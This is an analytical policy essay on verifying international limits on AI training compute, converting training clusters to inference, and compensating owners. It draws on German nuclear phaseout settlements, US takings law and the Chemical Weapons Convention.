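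Even under a cap, better methods alone would allow a run worth nine times today's largest, unless governments also restricted research (third row of the table).

### What inspectors could check

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that declared work is what the owner says it is, and that nobody is doing undeclared work at known or hidden sites. A giant training site that switches to serving customers is already known, so the main difficulty is checking what the owner says the site is being used for.

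One method is compute accounting, which Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The owner keeps a register of everything the chips did, and inspectors check it. The site passes if the unexplained chip time is too short for a forbidden training run.

This is hard at a large site. In a 30-day month, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours, and a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 2.8 million of them. The owner would have to account for more than 96% of the hours to rule out a single run. Under the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the owner would have to account for more than 99.6%. Ordinary repairs and idle time could easily exceed the remaining 0.4%.

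Inspectors could check the register by re-running a random sample of the declared work and comparing the results. Suppose they divide the month's computing time into 72,000 blocks of 1,000 chip-hours each, and a re-run always exposes a false entry. If they sample a fraction *f* of the blocks and the forbidden work takes up *k* of them, the chance of catching it is 1 − (1 − *f*)*ᵏ*.

| Forbidden work | Blocks it fills | Chance of detection if inspectors re-run 0.1% | If they re-run 1% |
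|---|---|---|---|
| A run of 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,800 | 94% | Nearly 100% |
| A run of 10²⁴ FLOP | 280 | 24% | 94% |
| One experiment of 10²¹ FLOP | Less than one | 0.1% | 1% |

Re-running 0.1% of the work would take only about 100 chips, and 1% about 1,000. Sampling could catch large training runs using little compute, but it would be almost useless for catching a single experiment of the size behind many past advances.

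A re-run may not always expose a false entry. Baker and colleagues list tests for detecting faked code and data among the unsolved problems. Rival governments would also have to build a small cluster that they both trusted not to leak secrets. Even accurately reported inference is hard to reproduce, because chips don't always give exactly the same output twice. The owner would have to store customers' prompts too, because a re-run needs the same inputs.

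A limit on network traffic would require much less information. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. At the rate in the batching example, the 16 servers in such a group would send out about 300 kilobytes of text a second. With a limit of one megabyte a second, they could serve customers normally, though long prompts or video might need a higher limit. Sending the terabyte of adjustments from one training step would take more than 11 days, compared with a few seconds on the original network.

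Scher and Thiergart think this would require only small changes to existing equipment, and that inspectors would need physical access but wouldn't need to see any code. The limit suits a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP or higher much better than the treaty's, because a group of 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP by itself in about three months. It also wouldn't stop the chips from generating attempts for reinforcement learning, because these leave the building as text, just like customers' answers. Training methods that exchange less data would weaken it further.

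The other methods vary widely in readiness. Ansari (2026) rated 20 of them in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and concluded that those most useful for a treaty are the least mature. The table also draws on the other verification papers, which give almost no figures for lost capacity, so that column is a rough estimate.

| Method | Readiness | Capacity lost | What the inspector learns |
|---|---|---|---|
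| Billing and usage records | In use, one provider at a time | Almost none | Who used which chips, and for how long |
| Power meters | In use for rough totals | Almost none | How busy the site is, but not with what |
| Resident inspectors | Possible now | Little | As much as the agreement allows |
| Network limits | Small changes to equipment | Little for text inference | Almost nothing |
| Devices that tap traffic between chips | Need development; the strongest need redesigned hardware | Unknown | Data passing between chips, ideally inside a sealed device |
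| Sampled re-running | Needs trusted clusters and better tests | About 0.1% to 1% | Code, weights and some customers' prompts, ideally inside a sealed machine |
| Counters built into chips | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to spread | Under 1% of the chip's area | The number of operations |

New built-in counters would come too late for most of today's clusters, because they would take five and a half to eight years to arrive and Alphabet assumes its servers last about six. H100s already count their own operations, but Ansari thinks those counters would offer the weakest protection against a determined owner, because engineers designed them to find faults. Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about attaching a sealed processor to existing chips. They thought engineers could design and test one in under two years.

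Software can already distinguish training from other work using signals such as power draw and network traffic. In cooperative tests, it identified AI training correctly 95% of the time, according to Ansari. But if a site ran 10,000 jobs a month and 10 were forbidden training, software with a 5% error rate in both directions would flag nine or ten of those and about 500 permitted jobs. Inspectors would have to investigate about 50 alarms for each real violation. Nobody has systematically tested how accurate the software is when an owner is trying to evade detection.

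Until the technology improves, people would have to do much of the checking. American regulators have kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Ghaffary reported that Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to its employees'. Whistleblower programs and staff interviews need little new technology, but Baker and colleagues think it is unclear how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

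Hidden data centers are a separate problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has located facilities holding only about 15% of the world's AI chips, though it can name the owners of more than three quarters of them. A registry of every chip's location would close much of this gap, and seven of the eight proposals they compared include one. Satellites can reliably spot sites above about 10 megawatts, but smaller ones look like ordinary buildings. Restrictions that push AI work into large, declared data centers therefore make it easier to monitor, and repurposed clusters are already in such data centers.

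### Reading what customers ask

Inspectors cannot tell from operation counts whether an agent is fixing a bank's website or improving a training method. If a restriction covers research, they would also have to know what the model is working on. Scher suggests running automatic classifiers over prompts, tool use and answers. He expects that companies could easily add AI research to the uses they already screen for, but would find it hard to prove to outsiders that the screening covers everything.

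Companies already do screening on this scale internally. An online monitor checks every action of Anthropic's research agents before it takes effect. In August it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, according to Mint. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

However, monitoring customers' use takes compute that the owner could otherwise sell. If it took the same 20% of extra compute as OpenAI's monitoring, a site with 100,000 chips could sell the work of about 83,000. In the earlier example of a $30,000 chip, a one-sixth cut in income after conversion would raise the owner's loss from $8,460 to about $13,300.

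The rules themselves may be the larger burden. Software development has been the main source of growth in inference demand, and the models that customers pay most to use for coding are also the most capable of AI research. A classifier strict enough to stop that research would also block many ordinary programmers. Many customers, such as hospitals and banks, might also refuse to let an inspector's software read their prompts.

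Governments could instead let chips run only approved models that can't do AI research. Scher says there is no reliable way to prove that a model lacks an ability. A cautious regulator would therefore approve only weak models, and the site would lose its best coding customers. In both cases, getting the assurance reduces *V*₁, the income that reuse was supposed to protect.

### How much reuse fits with how much assurance

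The table sets out the trade-off for each restriction, assuming that inspectors have access to the large sites and only today's methods.

| Restriction | Reuse that can continue | What inspectors must confirm | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding back one large run | Everything else | That the run hasn't resumed | High for that run, but little overall restraint |
| Capping runs at 10²⁵ FLOP | Inference, research and smaller training runs | That no job exceeds the cap | Fairly high for large runs, none for research |
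| Capping runs at 10²⁴ FLOP | The same, with much smaller training runs | Almost every chip-hour | Moderate |
| Restricting all frontier R&D | Existing models and work unrelated to frontier AI | What agents and experiments are for | Moderate for large experiments, low for small ones and for agents |
| Halting new data centers or chips | Everything | That nobody builds or delivers them | High for growth, none for training |
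| Restricting inference as well | Approved models and work unrelated to AI | Which models run, or that the chips are off | High if the chips are off, lower if they run |

Owners could provide some assurance by making conversion harder to reverse. A site that let inspectors remove most of the switches joining its servers could still serve customers, and would need less intrusive checks because it couldn't easily run a giant training job. But its owner would lose the chance to resume training when the ban ends. No owner would give up that chance for a two-week pause. In the example of the $30,000 chip, whose training life is three years, the chance is worth nothing if the ban lasts three years or more.

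## Deciding who bears the remaining loss

Opposition to a restriction depends on who loses as well as how much they lose. In the earlier example, a ban on all frontier R&D cut chip owners' income by $56 billion a year, and most of that went to other users through cheaper computing. Five companies own 71% of the chips, so their share of the loss would be about $40 billion, or $8 billion each on average. A company facing a loss that large has a strong reason to fight the rule, while a hospital that saves a few thousand dollars on software may not notice the savings.

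### Which groups reuse protects

A cloud company that has been turning customers away may lose very little, because it can rent them the freed chips. Google can also move chips to its own advertising business. Oracle is more exposed to losses, because its leases outlast its customers' contracts.

Developers that rent their chips own little hardware, so their contracts determine how much of the loss they bear. Anthropic could soon return the chips it rents from SpaceX, but it would have to keep paying for most of those it rents from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and it would have to find customers for them itself.

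Reuse helps a developer pay those bills but does much less for its market value. Suppose investors value a developer at $500 billion and attribute $150 billion of that to its existing models. If the freed chips let it sell a third more of its existing services, the value of those models might rise to $200 billion, while the ban could wipe out most of the other $350 billion. The ban would offset some of this loss by stopping competitors from releasing better models, so the developer's existing ones would earn money for longer. Under a FLOP cap, that advantage would shrink as smaller competitors trained models up to the limit.

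Reuse hurts chipmakers because converted chips replace new orders. It protects lenders fairly well if rents cover the repayments or if lenders accept slower repayment, as in the earlier loan example.

Electric utilities earn the same from a megawatt-hour whatever the chips compute. A converted site would keep buying power, though its demand would rise and fall with its customers' working hours. The bigger risk is a half-built site that never opens after the utility has paid for a new line and substation. Unless the contract requires the data center's owner to pay for a minimum amount of power, the utility's other customers may have to cover the cost.

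The local area would keep the permanent jobs at a converted site but could lose construction work. Where local governments tax servers by value, their revenue would fall along with rents.

National governments have invested prestige as well as money. A government that bought a supercomputer partly to build its own frontier model could still let its scientists use the machine, but would have to abandon the model. Even a training cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would affect some public systems, since Germany's JUPITER could reach it in about five days.

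### What Germany paid for closing its reactors

Germany has already had to decide what to pay companies when a safety rule cut short the life of expensive plants. A 2002 law allotted each nuclear reactor a fixed amount of electricity to generate before it had to close. Owners could transfer unused allotments to newer reactors. In December 2010 a new government raised the allotments by enough for about 12 more years of operation per reactor.

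The Fukushima accident in Japan happened three months later. Germany withdrew the extra allotments and set a closing date for every reactor, the last by the end of 2022. It closed eight of its 17 reactors immediately, according to World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout*.

The utilities sued for compensation. Clean Energy Wire, a news service on German energy policy, cited an estimate that they claimed about €19 billion. The Federal Constitutional Court's press release on the ruling, *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016), explains why they received much less. The judges found no expropriation, because the state had limited the use of the reactors without acquiring anything. They also accepted that legislators could react to Fukushima even though the accident revealed no new danger.

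The judges did require a remedy for two losses. First, companies had invested in their reactors between December 2010 and March 2011, when the government had encouraged them to expect longer reactor lives. Second, RWE and Vattenfall could no longer generate all the electricity allotted to them in 2002 in their own reactors before the closing dates. They could have sold the remainder of their allotments to competitors, but the judges ruled that it was unreasonable to expect this of them. The state owed nothing for the 12 extra years themselves, because they were a political concession that the companies had barely had time to rely on.

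A 2018 law was meant to settle the matter for high hundreds of millions of euros. Vattenfall (2021) complained that the law left it facing a dominant buyer, E.ON, whose reactors had years of operation left. The law never took effect, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020), and the government had to start again. Parliament passed the final settlement in June 2021.

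The settlement valued the lost electricity at €33.22 per megawatt-hour, so RWE received about €860 million for the 25.9 million megawatt-hours it could not generate. RWE (2021) expected around €20 million more for its wasted investments. Vattenfall could sell 13 million megawatt-hours to E.ON, but only at €13.92 each. According to the German Environment Ministry's calculation, the state paid Vattenfall the difference of €19.30 on those. It paid the full price on the rest, which works out at about 35 million megawatt-hours.

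| Company | For electricity it could not generate | For wasted investments | Total from the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | €1,425 million | None | €1,425 million |
| RWE | €860 million | €20 million | €880 million |
| EnBW | None | €80 million | €80 million |
| E.ON | None | €42.5 million | €42.5 million |
| All four | €2,285 million | €142.5 million | €2,427.5 million |

The company totals come from Clean Energy Wire's *German govt decides amended nuclear law, settles disputes with plant operators*. They add up to about €2.428 billion, which matches the figure in the German Federal Government's *Compensation for the phaseout of nuclear power*.

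The state in effect applied the earlier formula for the loss on a chip, *V*₀ − *V*₁, to the electricity that Vattenfall sold. That sale reduced the state's bill by €181 million.

The differences in the companies' compensation fit the argument about reuse. WISE International, an anti-nuclear campaign group, reported claims of €8 billion by E.ON and €4.7 billion by Vattenfall, and analysts put RWE's at €6 billion. The state paid Vattenfall about 30% of its claim and RWE about 15%. E.ON received 0.5% because it could use its allotments in its own reactors.

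An AI developer that can switch its chips to serving its own customers resembles E.ON, and one that can only rent them to a competitor resembles Vattenfall. The comparison is limited because the 2002 allotments were compensation for an earlier restriction. The judges therefore gave them unusually strong protection, and no government has made AI developers a similar promise about training.

The money also came ten years after the decision. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the settlement ended a separate case that Vattenfall, a Swedish state-owned company, had brought before an international tribunal. Foreign owners of data centers might be able to bring similar cases where an investment treaty covers them.

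### When American law requires payment

Under the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, the US government must pay when it takes private property for public use. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, argued that Senator Bernie Sanders's plan to expropriate AI companies would violate the clause. A training limit would let owners keep their chips, but it could still be a "regulatory taking", a rule so severe that courts treat it like a seizure.

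Musser (2026), a law student, explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that a rule may automatically count as a taking if it eliminates all economically beneficial use of the property. Otherwise, judges apply the Penn Central test, which considers how much value the rule removed, whether it upset reasonable expectations the owner relied on when investing, and whether its "character" resembles an outright seizure. Musser notes that the meaning of "character" is often unclear.

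The test comes from a 1978 case about Grand Central Terminal in New York. Penn Central wanted to build an office tower above the station, and a developer had promised it at least $3 million a year. The city refused permission because the station was a protected landmark. The Supreme Court ruled that the city owed nothing, since the company could keep running the station as it had for 65 years and could transfer its unused building rights to nearby sites. The Court also refused to treat the space above the station as a separate property that the city had taken completely.

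A training limit that leaves inference lawful would put a data center owner in much the same position. The owner would keep a working site but lose one profitable use of it. An argument that the government had taken the whole of a separate "right to train" would probably fail for the same reason as the argument about the space above the station.

The economic loss also looks too small to support a takings claim. In the earlier example, the chip lost between 23% and 44% of its value, depending on what customers would pay. In Penn Central, the Court cited older cases in which it had upheld rules that cut land values by 75% and 87.5%. An owner would have a much better case if the government also banned inference and the chips had no other buyers. Even then, it is unclear whether the rule on total losses protects equipment as well as land. Musser describes a case about tobacco companies' trade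 secrets in which two judges disagreed on that point.

A company that bought chips in late 2026, after OpenAI's pauses and Amodei's call for checkpoints, could hardly argue that it had no warning of a restriction. It would have a stronger claim to compensation if the government had explicitly encouraged it to build. In a 1984 case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court required payment where the government had promised by statute to keep the data secret. Similarly, the German judges protected investments that a law had encouraged.

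Reuse therefore weakens an owner's claim, especially if the owner has modern chips and waiting customers. The owner of a remote site with poor connections and no backup power might still have a case, because courts examine each property separately.

No American court appears to have ruled on a compute cap. An online article, *The Nationalization of AI Labs*, argues that caps could trigger takings claims if they destroyed a company's economic viability. Lawful inference would usually keep a company viable. *TakeTok*, a comment in the University of Chicago Legal Forum, argues that the government would owe no compensation even for banning a foreign app such as TikTok, though it finds little Supreme Court guidance. The Washington Examiner's *The government took your property without buying it* complains that courts have made compensation nearly impossible to collect, and if so, data center owners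 should expect little.

AI companies may do better with claims about trade secrets. xAI sued California in December 2025 over a law that requires developers to describe their training data. According to the Institute for Law & AI, xAI argues in part that the law interferes with its investment-backed expectations. In March 2026, a federal court refused to block the law, and xAI appealed.

A developer could bring a similar case if inspectors read its code to check that a cluster isn't being used for training, especially if the code leaked. Musser suggests that regulators offer companies arbitration over compensation, which would make a court less likely to strike down a whole law.

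ALEC's *Right to Compute Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, could be another obstacle for state governments. It would allow restrictions on computing only if they serve a "compelling government interest" that less restrictive means cannot achieve. The bill would not affect federal law.

Developers and chipmakers have weak claims to compensation, although reusing the data centers protects them least. In 1923 the Supreme Court refused to compensate Omnia, a company that had lost a valuable contract when the government requisitioned its supplier's steel. The Court reasoned that the government had taken the steel, and that Omnia's lost profit was only a consequence of that. A chipmaker whose customers cancel their orders after a ban would be in a similar position.

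### Converting chemical weapons plants

Governments can also let owners keep a dangerous plant on strict conditions. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires its members to destroy the plants that made chemical weapons, but it allows some to be converted to other uses. Article V, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Chemical Weapons Production Facilities*, limits conversion to "exceptional cases of compelling need". A government has to request permission, and the members decide together whether to grant it.

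The OPCW, which enforces the convention, sets out the detailed rules in *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*. A request to convert a plant must explain the economic need and how the plan will prevent the plant from keeping a standby capacity to make weapons. Inspectors visit within 90 days. If members approve, the owner must destroy all specialized equipment and remove any feature that distinguishes the buildings from ordinary peaceful ones. The converted plant may not handle the chemicals on the convention's two strictest lists.

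For ten years after the conversion, inspectors may enter at any time, see every area and take samples, and the government must report each year on what the plant does. The convention's executive council then decides which checks should continue. The government pays for the inspections unless the council decides otherwise.

By the end of 2023, the OPCW had certified that governments had destroyed 74 of the 97 plants declared by 14 countries and converted the other 23 (OPCW, 2025). Inspectors still visited two converted plants in 2024, both in Libya. India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention puts the number still under monitoring at seven.

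A similar rule for data centers might require owners to remove the network that joins their servers and accept inspections for years. The standard in Article V would be harder to copy. It requires that a converted plant be no easier to turn back into a weapons plant than any other peaceful factory. That works for chemical weapons because ordinary factories aren't ready to make nerve gas. But an ordinary AI data center can train models, so a converted cluster could meet the standard and still be able to train a frontier model. A meaningful standard would have to compare the cluster with a site full of inference-only chips, and the owner of training chips could meet that standard only by replacing them.

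The Chemical Weapons Convention also treats conversion as a rare exception. The argument for reuse depends on converting nearly every large cluster, which would give inspectors far more work than the OPCW has had with 23 converted plants.

### What a government can offer

A government may want to do more for owners than the law requires, because it needs their support or thinks they deserve it. Exempting existing sites is the cheapest offer. It suits a halt to construction but makes little sense for a training cap, since it would exempt the clusters most able to exceed the cap. Companies would also rush to finish new sites before the deadline, unless the cutoff were the day of the announcement. Germany's protection for investments ended on the day the government gave notice of its moratorium.

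Phasing in the restriction costs the treasury nothing and takes advantage of how quickly chips age. In the earlier example, the owner of a new chip loses nothing if the ban starts three years from now. But the delay seriously weakens safety, because at the growth rates assumed earlier for chips and methods, the largest possible training run would effectively be 729 times as large by then.

Following Germany's 2002 law, a government could instead phase in the restriction by giving each developer a fixed allowance of training compute to use up. It would also need to cap the size of each run, or a developer could use its whole allowance on one enormous model, perhaps after buying more allowance from competitors.

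Compensation is the most direct remedy, and it can end lawsuits, as it did in Germany. The cost depends on what the government covers. If the 3.1 million H100-equivalents that an R&D ban would free all resembled the chip in the example, covering the whole loss would cost about $26 billion, and covering only unrecovered spending would cost about $6.5 billion. Compensating every chip owner in the world for lower rents would cost far more, and taxpayers would mostly be replacing what other customers had saved on rent.

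Owners also know more than officials about what their clusters could have earned, and they have a reason to exaggerate. If companies expect generous payments, they may keep building sites that a restriction would make unprofitable. The German judges limited this problem by protecting only investments that the law had encouraged. They also did not require full compensation, which, according to the German Environment Ministry (2018), citing the ruling, only had to make the burden reasonable.

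A government could instead get something for its money by buying capacity for public research, though many of the newest chips would be poorly suited to scientific simulations. The purchases would also hold up rental prices across the market. If the price elasticity of demand is 1, other customers spend the same total whatever the price, so each dollar of public spending adds a dollar to owners' income and leaves other customers with fewer chips. Buying the chips outright, instead of renting them, would keep them away from developers when the ban ended.

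The government could guarantee demand by promising owners a minimum rent and paying the difference if the market fell below it, much as Germany did for the electricity that Vattenfall sold to E.ON. Lenders would then have more reason to extend their loans. The guarantee would cost nothing if demand kept growing, but if the government guaranteed $1.60 an hour on 3.1 million H100-equivalents and the market rent fell to $1, it would owe about $16 billion a year.

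The guarantee would have to exclude chips installed after the announcement, or it would encourage companies to buy more and enlarge the overhang. Chipmakers would therefore gain little from it. The guarantee would also give the government a financial reason to keep inference legal, even for an existing model that turned out to be dangerous, because banning that model would lower rents and increase the government's payout.
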